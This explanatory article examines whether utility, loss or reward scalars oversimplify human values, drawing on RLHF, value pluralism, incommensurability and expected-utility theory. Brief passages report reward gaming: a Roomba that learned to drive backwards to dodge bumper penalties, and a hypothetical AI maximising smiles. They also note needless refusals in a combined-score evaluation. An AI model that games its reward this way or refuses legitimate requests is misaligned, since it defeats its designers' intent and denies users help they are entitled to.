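# Representing human values or neural network training with a single number: the objection that it is too simple

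## What is claimed to be lost when something is reduced to one number

People who design and study AI systems often put complicated things on a single scale. Decision theorists describe a person's preferences with a utility. Engineers score a chatbot's answers with a reward and track a neural network's progress in training by its loss. Each of these is a scalar, which is one real number rather than a list of numbers (a vector) or a richer structure. The undercomplexity critique is the objection that one number is too simple for some of these jobs, because it discards structure that people need to choose well, understand what a network has learned, or optimise safely.

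"Undercomplexity" is a descriptive label with no founding text, and the objection also appears under other names. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, treats utility, loss and reward functions as equivalent, and says the difficulty arises when several independent objectives matter at once and nobody can reduce one to another. But the three kinds of number serve different purposes, so an argument against one may not apply to the others.

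### Utility, loss and reward

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, their utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 90, 14 and 0 if only the order matters.

A neural network consists of simple calculating units joined in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's parameters as the numbers that it learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters on examples to reduce a number called the loss, which is usually the average error over many examples.

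Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the procedure with a ball on dark ground. Suppose that a network has only two parameters. They fix a position on the ground, like map coordinates, and the loss is the height at that position. Nobody can see the lowest point, but a ball will roll a little way downhill if someone lets it go, and the person can stop it, let it go again, and carry on like this until the ground is flat. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Training moves every parameter a small step against its own slope:

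θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

Here J is the loss, θᵢ is one of the parameters, and ε is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers the loss, but training may settle at a local minimum instead of the lowest point.

Gradient descent gives engineers a practical reason to want one number. With a single loss, it is clear which direction counts as downhill. With two losses, a step that lowers one can raise the other. Somebody then has to decide how large an increase in one is worth a given decrease in the other. If they express that decision as a pair of weights, one for each loss, the weighted sum is a single number again.

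Reward is the number that a learning agent receives after its actions and that training teaches it to accumulate. In a video game, the reward can be the score. There is no ready-made score for a good letter of condolence, so the developers of language models ask people instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' questions. They collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer with one number. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A 2026 statistical treatment with the same title describes the second step as fitting a hidden utility to comparisons. It adds that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, since adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing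 observable.

### Three options with the same average

Suppose someone scores three options on two values, each out of ten. Option A gets (8, 2), option B gets (5, 5) and option C gets (2, 8).

| Option | Scores | Average | Lower of the two scores | Average with the first value marked out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 5 | 2 | 41 |
| B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| C | (2, 8) | 5 | 2 | 14 |

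The average gives three different options the same number, and a person who sees only the 5 cannot tell which option it came from. It also cannot show that A and C are incomparable, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces the same restriction to the data that developers collect, since the people who compare answers must generally state a preference and may not reply "incomparable". If every pair in such a data set has an order, that is partly because people were not allowed to answer otherwise.

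A's 8 has also made up for its 2. This third effect comes from averaging, and other ways of producing a single number can avoid it. If each option is judged by the lower of its two scores, B wins, because a high score on one value no longer makes up for a low score on the other. So a critic who dislikes such trade-offs has an argument against sums and averages, which a defender can often answer by choosing another formula.

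As the last column shows, A wins easily if the first value is scored out of 100 instead of 10, although the options themselves haven't changed. Averaging two values therefore assumes an exchange rate between them. Much of the dispute in value theory is about whether such a rate exists and where it could come from.

Some comparisons need no exchange rate. An option at (4, 4) is worse than B on both values, so nobody who cares about those values has a reason to pick it over B. But moving between any two of A, B and C gains on one value and loses on the other. All three are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another.

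Weighted sums can miss parts of that frontier. If the first value has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, A scores 2 + 6w, C scores 8 − 6w, and B always scores 5. A wins when w is above one half, C wins when it is below, and all three tie when it is exactly one half. If B is replaced with (4, 4), the new option is on the frontier, because neither A nor C beats it on both values. But no weights will select it, because it always scores 4 and the better of A and C always scores at least 5. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, give this limitation as one of their reasons for keeping several objectives separate.

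Keeping values separate does not settle which option to take, however. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this objection to systems that compute a whole frontier of options. To act, such a system still has to choose one. It can break the tie arbitrarily, ask a human every time, or use implicit weights, which bring back the exchange rate between values.

### The purpose of the summary

Every summary loses information, so a critic who objects to a single number on those grounds has to name a purpose for which the lost information matters. For example, a traveller can't decide whether to pack a coat from a city's mean annual temperature alone, but this isn't a flaw in the mean, because nobody computes it for that purpose.

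Adding two scores together hides the individual scores. That loses nothing of interest if the scores are a person's savings in two accounts, because (8, 2) and (5, 5) buy the same things. If they are the helpfulness and safety of a chatbot's answer, the safety score of 2 may be the one fact that matters. Bao and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. A single combined score tends to produce either a needless refusal or unsafe help, and it cannot show whether helpfulness or safety was sacrificed. They use the term "scalar fallacy" for the assumption that values add up linearly and compensate for one another. They object to treating a high average score as enough evidence of a well-behaved system, not to learning from human preferences.

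They also ran a small trial, writing 91 prompts in which objectives conflict, legitimate stakeholders disagree or necessary information is missing, and collecting 364 answers from four models. Only 13.7% of the answers handled the difficulty as the researchers wanted, or 27.2% counting partial successes. Some of the failures looked cautious or accurate but skipped a step, such as asking whether the user had authorisation. The trial shows that an ordinary check for helpfulness and safety can miss such failures. It doesn't show whether training on a single number caused them, because nobody compared models trained on one score with models trained on several.

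### Representation, explanation and optimisation

Critics who say that one number is too simple may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The representation claim is that no number ranks the options correctly. On this view, a better formula would not solve the problem with A and C, because any formula will rank one above the other or make them equal, and neither is true. *The Specification Trap* takes its version of the claim from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values often share no common measure (a strong form of value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values). If he is right, the paper argues, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, but the argument depends mostly on that premise. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes a similar point based on engineering: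 developers may write down rich principles for a model in ordinary language, but they must still turn those principles into one score per answer before they can train on them.

Defenders reply that the standard statistical model of comparisons "does not claim that human values are literally scalar", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The score stands for whatever the judges were responding to in the answers they happened to see, and should not be read as an absolute measurement. Someone can fully accept Berlin's pluralism and still find such a score useful. Critics therefore have to show that the score goes wrong on choices people care about, which is harder than showing that values are plural.

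According to the explanation claim, the number exists and may be perfectly accurate, but it hides how the thing works. Suppose that one network misses the right answers to two problems by 1 and by 7, and another misses both by 5. The squared errors add up to 50 for each network (1 + 49 and 25 + 25), so both have an average squared error of 25, even though they have learned different things. In a more realistic example from Hanada, several of the dogs in a set of training pictures are Siberian huskies standing in snow, and a network may learn the pattern "snow means dog". On those pictures, it does as well as a network that has learned about dogs.

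A second test, on dogs indoors, would expose the mistake, and that test would also report a number. So the husky example supports using several numbers, or well-chosen ones, more than it supports rejecting numbers altogether. Some researchers also want to look inside the network. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) proposes to study how patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure through the loss landscape, which represents the loss as a height above every possible setting of the parameters. A defender can fairly say that nobody designed the loss to explain anything. The objection applies only to people who treat a falling loss as an account of what a network has learned.

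According to the optimisation claim, a number can be a fair measure and still a bad target. A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. The programmer connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper. Hits on the front bumper are a good count of collisions as long as a robot drives forwards, but the Roomba learned to drive backwards, which made the count useless. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) imagines the same failure on a larger scale, with an AI that adopts the number of smiling faces as its measure of success because happy people tend to smile.

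These stories show less about single numbers than they seem to. The Roomba's problem was an omission, since it had no rear bumper, and scoring speed and bumps separately would not have fixed that. Anyone who blames the single number itself has to explain why combining measures adds to the danger. The usual explanation is that a total lets an optimiser push one ingredient to an extreme and use the gain to offset neglect of the rest. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites an alternative from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw reaching a goal as keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. A human body works somewhat like this, since no improvement in blood sugar makes up for a fever of 43 degrees.

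Even Ashby's picture can be represented with a single number, by giving a state a utility of 1 when every variable is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Since a scalar can respect limits, the objection applies to sums without them. But the 0-or-1 utility is flat nearly everywhere, so it gives gradient-based training no guidance. Engineers therefore have a reason to go back to smooth sums, in which a gain in one variable can make up for a loss in another.

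A company's annual profit shows that the three claims are distinct. The figure may be exactly right as a sum of money, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the company earned the money from a good product or from selling its buildings. Paying managers strictly by profit may also soon harm the company.

### Complexity of value

Readers easily confuse the undercomplexity critique with the similarly named complexity of value thesis. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky holds that an AI would need preferences containing a large amount of information to do the right things without further human guidance. By complexity he means roughly the length of the shortest program that would do the job. To illustrate this, he uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good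 reputation, and he holds that no page of code could capture it.

Yudkowsky tests the claim that some values reduce to others, such as that freedom matters only because it makes people happy, by looking for a more efficient way to produce happiness. A weak happiness maximiser might promote freedom because a small push towards it makes people happier. A powerful one would produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness and would no longer promote freedom. If that outcome seems to lack something, then we don't value freedom only for the sake of happiness.

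Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* he imagines a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, and that replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. He argues that no short formula will do, partly because hardly any 1,000-byte strings can be compressed even to 990 bytes. That is true of random strings, but human values came from evolution and culture rather than a random draw, so the argument supports a presumption at most. He grants that there is no central demonstration that all the proposed simplifications must fail. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, questions how complex and fragile human values really are.

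A utility function can be enormously complicated and still output a single number. For example, a program ten thousand pages long could take in a full description of a possible future and print 0.83. A person's height and weight form a vector, even though they are simple to write down. The complexity of values therefore doesn't determine how many scales they need. *Value is Fragile* mentions "more than one dimension of human value", which can suggest that value needs several scales, but it also describes minds in terms of their utility functions. The mind without boredom is missing an ingredient of value, and its utility function would still output one number if that ingredient were added.

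Someone can therefore hold either position without the other. One person may think that value takes a library to specify but that a single utility sums it up with nothing lost. Another may accept the representation claim and deny the complexity of value, thinking that only liberty and equality matter and that no exchange rate holds between them.

### How far alignment research relies on one scale

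Critics of single numbers could be attacking a position that nobody holds. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. They started from four heavily cited papers and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

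By their count, 87% of the papers used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. Although 90% treated values as measurable, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values.

The way the sample was drawn pushes these figures up. Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods. Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising because learning from human feedback has utility maximisation built in. The sample also stops at 2024, before most of the recent work that tries to represent several values at once. Still, the habit extends beyond these 94 papers. A separate literature review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), accepted preferences as a viable expression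 of values in its rules for choosing papers, and says this was based on its authors' prior knowledge.

Smart and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to seeing human values as individual, static and monist. Monism is the view that a single value explains the worth of everything else. This conclusion does not follow from the counts. An engineer can maximise a score because gradient-based training requires one, and still treat it as a rough proxy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends.

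The survey also cannot settle the matter by counting monist papers, because its annotators often disagreed about which papers were monist. They gave the same answer about utility maximisation 84% of the time and about preferences and principles 86% of the time, but about monism or pluralism only 54% of the time. Their score on that question was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper puts overall agreement at around 85%, yet the fifteen questions in its own table average about 70%. Its evidence that alignment papers calculate on one scale is fairly good, but its evidence about how many of their authors believe value itself has only one scale is weaker.

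## Value pluralism and incommensurable values

Monism and pluralism are claims about how many basic values there are, and both are compatible with a formula that ranks options. This may be one reason annotators struggle to tell from a paper's methods which view its authors hold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains that, for pluralists, there are several values that do not reduce to each other or to some higher value. For example, someone who values pleasure but also thinks knowledge is worth having even when it pleases nobody is a pluralist, while a hedonist who values only pleasure is a monist.

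### Plural values and common units

A pluralist can accept a fixed exchange rate between values. Suppose someone values pleasure and knowledge, each for its own sake, and thinks a unit of knowledge is always worth three units of pleasure. If k and p are the amounts of knowledge and pleasure in an option, then 3k + p ranks every option. Knowledge and pleasure are still distinct values, even though a single number combines them.

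Other pluralists deny that any such rate exists. They say the values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement. Chang, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on the subject, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a regular pentagon to its diagonal. But both lengths have a place on the number line, and the diagonal is plainly longer (about 1.618 times the side), so things without a common unit can be easy to rank. Similarly, somebody may be sure that oatmeal makes a better breakfast than cereal and have no idea how much better.

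Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This is a more serious problem for a single scale, because such options cannot even be ranked. Philosophers use different terms for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls them incommensurable, while Chang keeps "incomparable" for pairs where nobody can say anything positive about how the two compare. Chang also insists that every comparison must be made in some respect, so asking whether Mozart was better than Michelangelo makes no sense until someone adds "as a creative artist" or "at chess".

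Pluralism doesn't imply incomparability. Music and sculpture call for different talents, and Mozart and Michelangelo may be hard to rank for creativity. Chang asks the reader to imagine Talentlessi, a very bad artist in Michelangelo's field. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, so the difference between their arts doesn't by itself make comparison impossible.

Monism doesn't guarantee comparability either. Chang takes from John Stuart Mill the idea that a single value can vary in quality as well as quantity. The slow pleasure of lying in the sun and the sharp pleasure of long-awaited good news, for example, may be hard to rank. The only safe inference here is that incomparable options have no common measure, because if a single unit measured the overall worth of both, one would be worth more or they would be worth the same.

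In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argues that a society may be right to restrict liberty in order to reduce inequality, but that it still loses some liberty, and nobody should disguise the loss by calling the result a truer kind of freedom. A pluralist who thinks liberty and equality can be weighed on a common scale can accept all of this. Berlin also denied that all values can be graded on one scale, which needs a separate argument. The argument against utility functions in *The Specification Trap* depends on this second claim, and pluralism alone would not support it.

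### Regret after a right choice

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker looked to regret for evidence that there is more than one kind of value. A scientist who rightly gives up a holiday to finish an important experiment may still reasonably regret missing the holiday. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* calls this the argument from rational regret. According to a commentator in BEARS, an online review service at Brown University, the reasoning is that if the lost good were of the same kind as the greater good, the greater good would lack nothing that the lesser one had, and there would be nothing to regret. Reasonable regret therefore requires at least two kinds of good.

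Hurka (1996), in *Author Replies to Critics*, says that a person can reasonably regret losing a good even when it is only a different instance of the same kind as the good gained. Suppose a parent who thinks that only pleasure matters can give ten units of it to one child or seven to the other. Giving the ten is right, but the second child's pleasure was never part of the first child's, so the parent has lost something and can reasonably regret it. By contrast, somebody who takes ten sweets from a bag instead of seven has nothing to regret. Hurka makes the same point about pleasures at different times. As McIntyre (1996) explains, Hurka's underlying view is that people should divide their feelings between goods in proportion to their value, so the lesser good should still get some.

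Hooker (1996) considered this reply conclusive, while the commentator in BEARS still thought Stocker's argument was good. Stocker (1996) answered that his account had never required plural values for many sorts of regret, and that Hurka had not refuted the arguments he actually gave. Hurka is a moderate pluralist, so he was not defending his own theory of value. The example of the two children seems to refute the argument in its simple form, but it leaves open whether some regrets, perhaps including the scientist's, have a character that only plural values explain.

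But even if the argument from regret succeeded, it would be a weak objection to a single scale. The scientist was right because the experiment was better than the holiday, so a utility function can rank the two options. James Griffin made a related point about what cannot be replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate but still misses the chocolate.

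### Friendship, money and ways of valuing

Joseph Raz argued that some goods could not exist unless people refused to compare them with others. Most married people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz explains this by arguing that believing companionship and money cannot be compared is part of being capable of companionship. Someone who does compare them makes no mistake in reasoning and may have a fulfilling life, but will not have this kind of companionship. Raz does not say that companionship is worth more than money, since that would mean everyone who gave up company for money was acting against reason, which he denies.

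Chang has two main objections. The first is that even if people have to believe their friends are beyond comparison with cash in order to be good friends, the belief may still be false. The second is that people who indignantly refuse to sell a friend seem to think the friend is worth more than the money, which would make the two comparable. The second objection is convincing when the offer is one dollar, but less so against Raz's reason for denying that companionship is worth more than money, since someone who takes a well-paid job far from home doesn't look irrational.

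If Chang is right, a single scale can represent even the judgement that no sum of money is worth as much as a friendship. For example, a friendship could have the value 2, and m dollars the value m/(m + 1). More money would then always be better, but its value would stay below 1, so no sum would match the friendship.

Elizabeth Anderson based her account of goodness on the ways people value things, such as admiring a painting, feeling loyalty to a friend or using a tool. On this account, calling a thing good means roughly that it is rational to take some such favourable attitude to it. She held that if comparing two goods serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is better, and she thought that this happens often. It would be foolish and boring to rank every work of art by its beauty, and people may reasonably follow their whims on a free Sunday. Someone who could save their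 dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what they owe to each, instead of working out which of the two is worth more.

Chang replies that people sometimes need the comparisons that Anderson calls pointless. For example, the staff of a burning museum who can carry out only one painting have a good reason to ask which is better. The case of the mother is harder because there is a choice to make, and Anderson claims that comparing overall value is the wrong way to make it. This is an objection to letting a total decide, but it doesn't show that the total would be false. If there is no truth about which is worth more, the number serves no purpose, but it isn't mistaken.

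### The small-improvement argument

None of these arguments shows directly that two options can fail to be better, worse or equal. The small-improvement argument tries to, and it does not depend on any theory of friendship or regret. Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958. Raz's example is about a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Call the legal career L, the musical career M, and a slightly improved legal career, with somewhat better pay, L+. The argument has three premises:

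1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.

If L and M were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than M. But L+ is better than L and not better than M, so L and M are not equally good. By the first premise, neither is better than the other, so none of the three ordinary relations (better than, worse than, equally good) holds between them.

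No assignment of real numbers can fit these judgements. If u(L) is the number assigned to L, and so on, the first premise rules out u(L) > u(M) and u(L) < u(M), which leaves u(L) = u(M). The second premise requires u(L+) > u(L), so u(L+) > u(M), which contradicts the third premise. The proof uses only the order of the numbers, so it applies equally to an average, a minimum or the output of an enormous program. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* concludes more generally that when options stand in this relation, numbers cannot represent even their order.

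The second premise is the least disputed. Some philosophers told Chang that extra pay makes the job better only as a legal career, not as a career in general. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies by repeating the argument with two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law, so that every comparison is made in the same respect. The serious objections are to the first and third premises, and to what follows if all three are true.

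### A ranking that nobody knows

Donald Regan objected that we are not entitled to the first premise, that neither option is better. The argument is most persuasive when the options are very different, and people find those comparisons hardest to get right. Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and nobody can tell which. In that case we should say that we don't know, instead of claiming that neither is better.

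Chang's first answer uses a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup, but not better than the coffee. People are usually the authority on what tastes better to them, so it is odd to suppose that they are missing a hidden fact. A critic can accept this for drinks but deny it for careers, so Chang adds an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, taken advice from around the world, and concluded that neither shows more talent. The members think they have found positive evidence that neither is ahead, and they do not feel uncertain. Chang says that anyone who calls this an error has to explain why people make it so regularly.

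Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on any particular verdict. It starts with a legal career that is clearly worse than the musical one because the pay is terrible, and raises the pay in small steps until the legal career is clearly better. Chang finds it implausible that one extra dollar could take the legal career from worse to better. But if the two careers were exactly equal at some level of pay, fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, a difference of one dollar. So the two careers are never exactly equal, and at some level of pay the legal career is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the musical one.

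Someone who believes in an exact ranking will not be persuaded by this argument. On their view, if two careers are exactly equal in value, an extra dollar does make one better, and this seems wrong only because nobody could notice the difference. The step-by-step version makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't settle it. The committee example is better evidence, although experts who all agree can still be wrong.

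On Regan's reading, a correct ranking exists, so the claim that a single number cannot represent these values fails. The remaining objection is that exact scores convey false confidence. Anyone who scores one career 71 and the other 70 is guessing, and should give a range or a probability.

### A vague boundary

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks that "better than" is vague in the same way as "bald", and that apparent incomparability is nothing more than this vagueness. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question.

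Suppose that careers are scored for income and fulfilment, with (8, 2) for law and (2, 8) for music, and that the phrase "a good career" leaves open whether income counts for 40% of the total, 60%, or something in between. As the weight on income rises from 40% to 60%, the total for law rises from 4.4 to 5.6 and the total for music falls from 5.6 to 4.4. If the income score for law increases to 8.1, the improved legal career beats the original at every permitted weight, but it beats music only if income counts for more than about 49.6%. This reproduces the pattern of judgements in the small-improvement argument, even though each weight gives a complete ranking on a single scale.

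Broome calls each precise version of a vague term a sharpening. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. L+ is definitely better than L, but it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that L+ is better than M. The third premise is therefore not definitely true, and the argument does not establish that the three relations fail. *The small improvement argument* (2008) also objects that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

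Broome once had a more ambitious argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. Together with the existence of vagueness, this would rule out real incomparability. Luke Elson gives a counterexample about choosing a holiday destination. He prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland, so by the principle France must definitely be better. That could be true only if France were definitely large. Elson concludes in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the principle is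 either false or empty. Broome now accepts that it is not always true, though he still thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

His remaining argument for vagueness is that it explains more. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. If the route to Britain is very dangerous, the student should stay, and if it is safe, he should go. Between these extremes is a range of risks where neither choice is definitely better. As the route gets safer within that range, the case for leaving seems to get gradually stronger. Vagueness accounts for this because more and more sharpenings favour leaving. If staying and leaving were incomparable throughout the range, the comparison would stay the same within it and change abruptly at the end.

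Broome also imagines that the student turns down a fairly safe route on Monday and stays, then takes a more dangerous one on Tuesday. Neither choice is definitely worse than its alternative, but he ends up with the dangerous route when he could have had the safer one. Broome argues that only vagueness explains what has gone wrong. On any sharpening, one of the two choices was a mistake. If the safe route is better than staying, the mistake was Monday's choice. If it isn't, the dangerous route is worse than staying, and the mistake was Tuesday's. So the student definitely made a mistake, although there may be no answer as to when. Someone who thinks the options are incomparable has to say that each choice was permissible, and Broome himself once concluded that the student does nothing wrong.

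Chang thinks that hard cases differ from borderline ones, and offers a test. Jack and Jill have to sort items into piles, with nothing else depending on the result. If they put a borderline bald man in different piles, they have no real disagreement and could settle the matter by tossing a coin. If they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they can't settle it that way, because there is something to argue about. The test shows that people treat the two cases differently, but they may argue about creativity because they care about it, and a term can be both vague and important. Chang replies that every existing account of vagueness lets people settle borderline cases arbitrarily, so anyone who wants a kind of vagueness that forbids this has to explain it. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that the vagueness view can account for most of the puzzling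 features of hard choices without the collapsing principle.

If Broome is right, the critic is still partly right about representation. No scale for careers is uniquely correct, and a score that ranks law above music is more precise than the facts are. But many scales are acceptable, and someone who picks one and sticks to it will never rank two options in a way that is definitely wrong, and will also avoid the student's mistake.

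### A fourth relation

Regan and Broome both assume that if two options are comparable, one is better or they are equal. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it. On her view, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, Chang imagines a series of artists from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that a tiny improvement in one respect could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If it can't, then Mozart is comparable with every artist in the series, including Michelangelo. But by the small-improvement argument, Mozart was neither better nor worse than Michelangelo, and they were not equal, so some other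 relation must hold between them.

This argument looks like the puzzle in which taking away one grain of sand never destroys a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chang replies that "comparable" isn't vague, because two things are either comparable or not. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

Chang also restricts the argument to cases where people can weigh one consideration against another, and accepts that in other cases a small change in one respect can make incomparable things comparable. Suppose that two people have well-being (10, 9) in one state of the world and (9, 10) in another, and that one state is better than another only if nobody is worse off in it. The two states are then incomparable. But if we raise the first person's well-being in the second state by one, to give (10, 10),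 that state becomes better than the first. A pluralist who follows Berlin may deny that liberty and equality can be weighed against each other, so even if the argument works for Mozart, it needs a further step before it applies to them.

Parity can also seem like a label for something left unexplained. *Parity Defined in Terms of*, a reply to Chang, describes her positive account of the relation as sketchy. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested a clearer account, in which two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either to the other. By combining permissible and required preferences, he identified fifteen possible relations, though he did not claim that all of them occur.

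Giving each option an interval instead of a point, like a measurement with error bars, also fails in cases like the two careers. On this approach, one option counts as better than another when its whole interval lies higher. *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that this is incompatible with parity, and a short proof shows why. Since L+ is better than L, the bottom of its interval is above the top of L's. Since L+ is not better than M, the bottom of its interval is no higher than the top of M's. So the top of M's interval is above the top of L's. The same reasoning applies to M+, a slightly improved musical career that is better than M but not better than L. It puts the top of L's interval above the top of M's, which contradicts the previous result.

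Parity therefore does not weaken the representation claim, and neither does the older view, held by Raz, that such options are incomparable. On either view, a person could know every fact, use every word precisely, and still find that no assignment of numbers gives the right order. Chang concludes for decision theory that if someone can regard two options as on a par, preference and indifference are not the only possible attitudes, and it is unclear how a standard utility function could represent them all.

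### Choosing without a ranking

People sometimes have to choose between options they cannot rank. Some theories of choice say that a choice is justified only if the option is at least as good as every alternative. Under these theories, someone who cannot rank a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist could not justify choosing either. Amartya Sen defended a weaker rule, which requires only that no alternative is better. Raz agreed that either career would then be a reasonable choice, and said that people use reasons to narrow down their options and choose among the rest by will. Chang thinks that a choice between options on a par can be justified, but not one between options that are truly beyond comparison.

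The weaker rule has to deal with Sartre's student and with similar sequences in which someone pays a little each time they switch careers and ends up where they began, with less money. These sequences are a version of the money pump, a standard argument in decision theory. Chang answers that a person can commit to one of two options on a par, and the commitment creates a new reason to stay with it. Broome objects that people often drift into a decision, and that even someone who has made commitments can still face options they cannot rank.

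Caspar Hare found a difficulty that arises in a single choice. Suppose that careers L and M are on a par, and would remain so if either paid slightly more. Call the better-paid versions L+ and M+. One ticket gives its holder L+ if a coin lands heads and M+ if it lands tails. A second ticket gives M on heads and L on tails. The first ticket seems better, since it offers the same two careers at the same odds with better pay. But if the coin lands heads, the first ticket gives L+ and the second gives M, and L+ is not better than M. If it lands tails, the first gives M+ and the second gives L, and M+ is not better than L. So the first ticket does not lead to a better career whichever way the coin lands. Hare argues for choosing it anyway. Someone who measures every outcome on one scale and compares average utilities avoids this difficulty, because u(L+) + u(M+) is always greater than u(L) + u(M).

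## When preferences can be written as one utility number

Comparing Hare's tickets by their average utility assumes that the numbers show more than the order of preference. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as 90, 14 and 0. But the two sets give different results when the choice is between coffee and a coin toss for tea or water. With the first set, the toss averages 2, the same as coffee. With the second, it averages 45, while coffee has a utility of only 14. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences determine the numbers closely enough for such averages to be meaningful.

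### The four conditions

Their theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with the probability of each. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with one entry. X ≿ Y means that the chooser likes X at least as much as Y. If Y ≿ X is also true, the chooser is indifferent (X ∼ Y). Otherwise, the chooser strictly prefers X (X ≻ Y). The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) lists four conditions, in which p and q are strictly between 0 and 1.

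| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | The chooser has a preference between any two lotteries or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | Someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p | Mixing the same chance of something else into both lotteries does not change the preference |
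| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q | A small enough risk of Z is worth taking for X, and a small enough chance of X is not worth giving up Y for |

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u gives each outcome o a number such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ P(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y) · u(o).

Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

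We can find the drinks' utilities by giving tea the value 1 and water the value 0, then offering the person a choice between coffee and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise. By continuity, they prefer the lottery when p is close to 1 and coffee when p is close to 0. Completeness rules out probabilities in between at which they can't compare the two, so at some probability, say 0.7, they are indifferent. Coffee then has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace coffee with this lottery wherever coffee occurs. For example, a half chance of coffee and a half chance of water is as good as a 35% chance of tea and water otherwise. Every lottery over the three drinks is as good as some chance of tea with water otherwise, and that chance is its expected utility.

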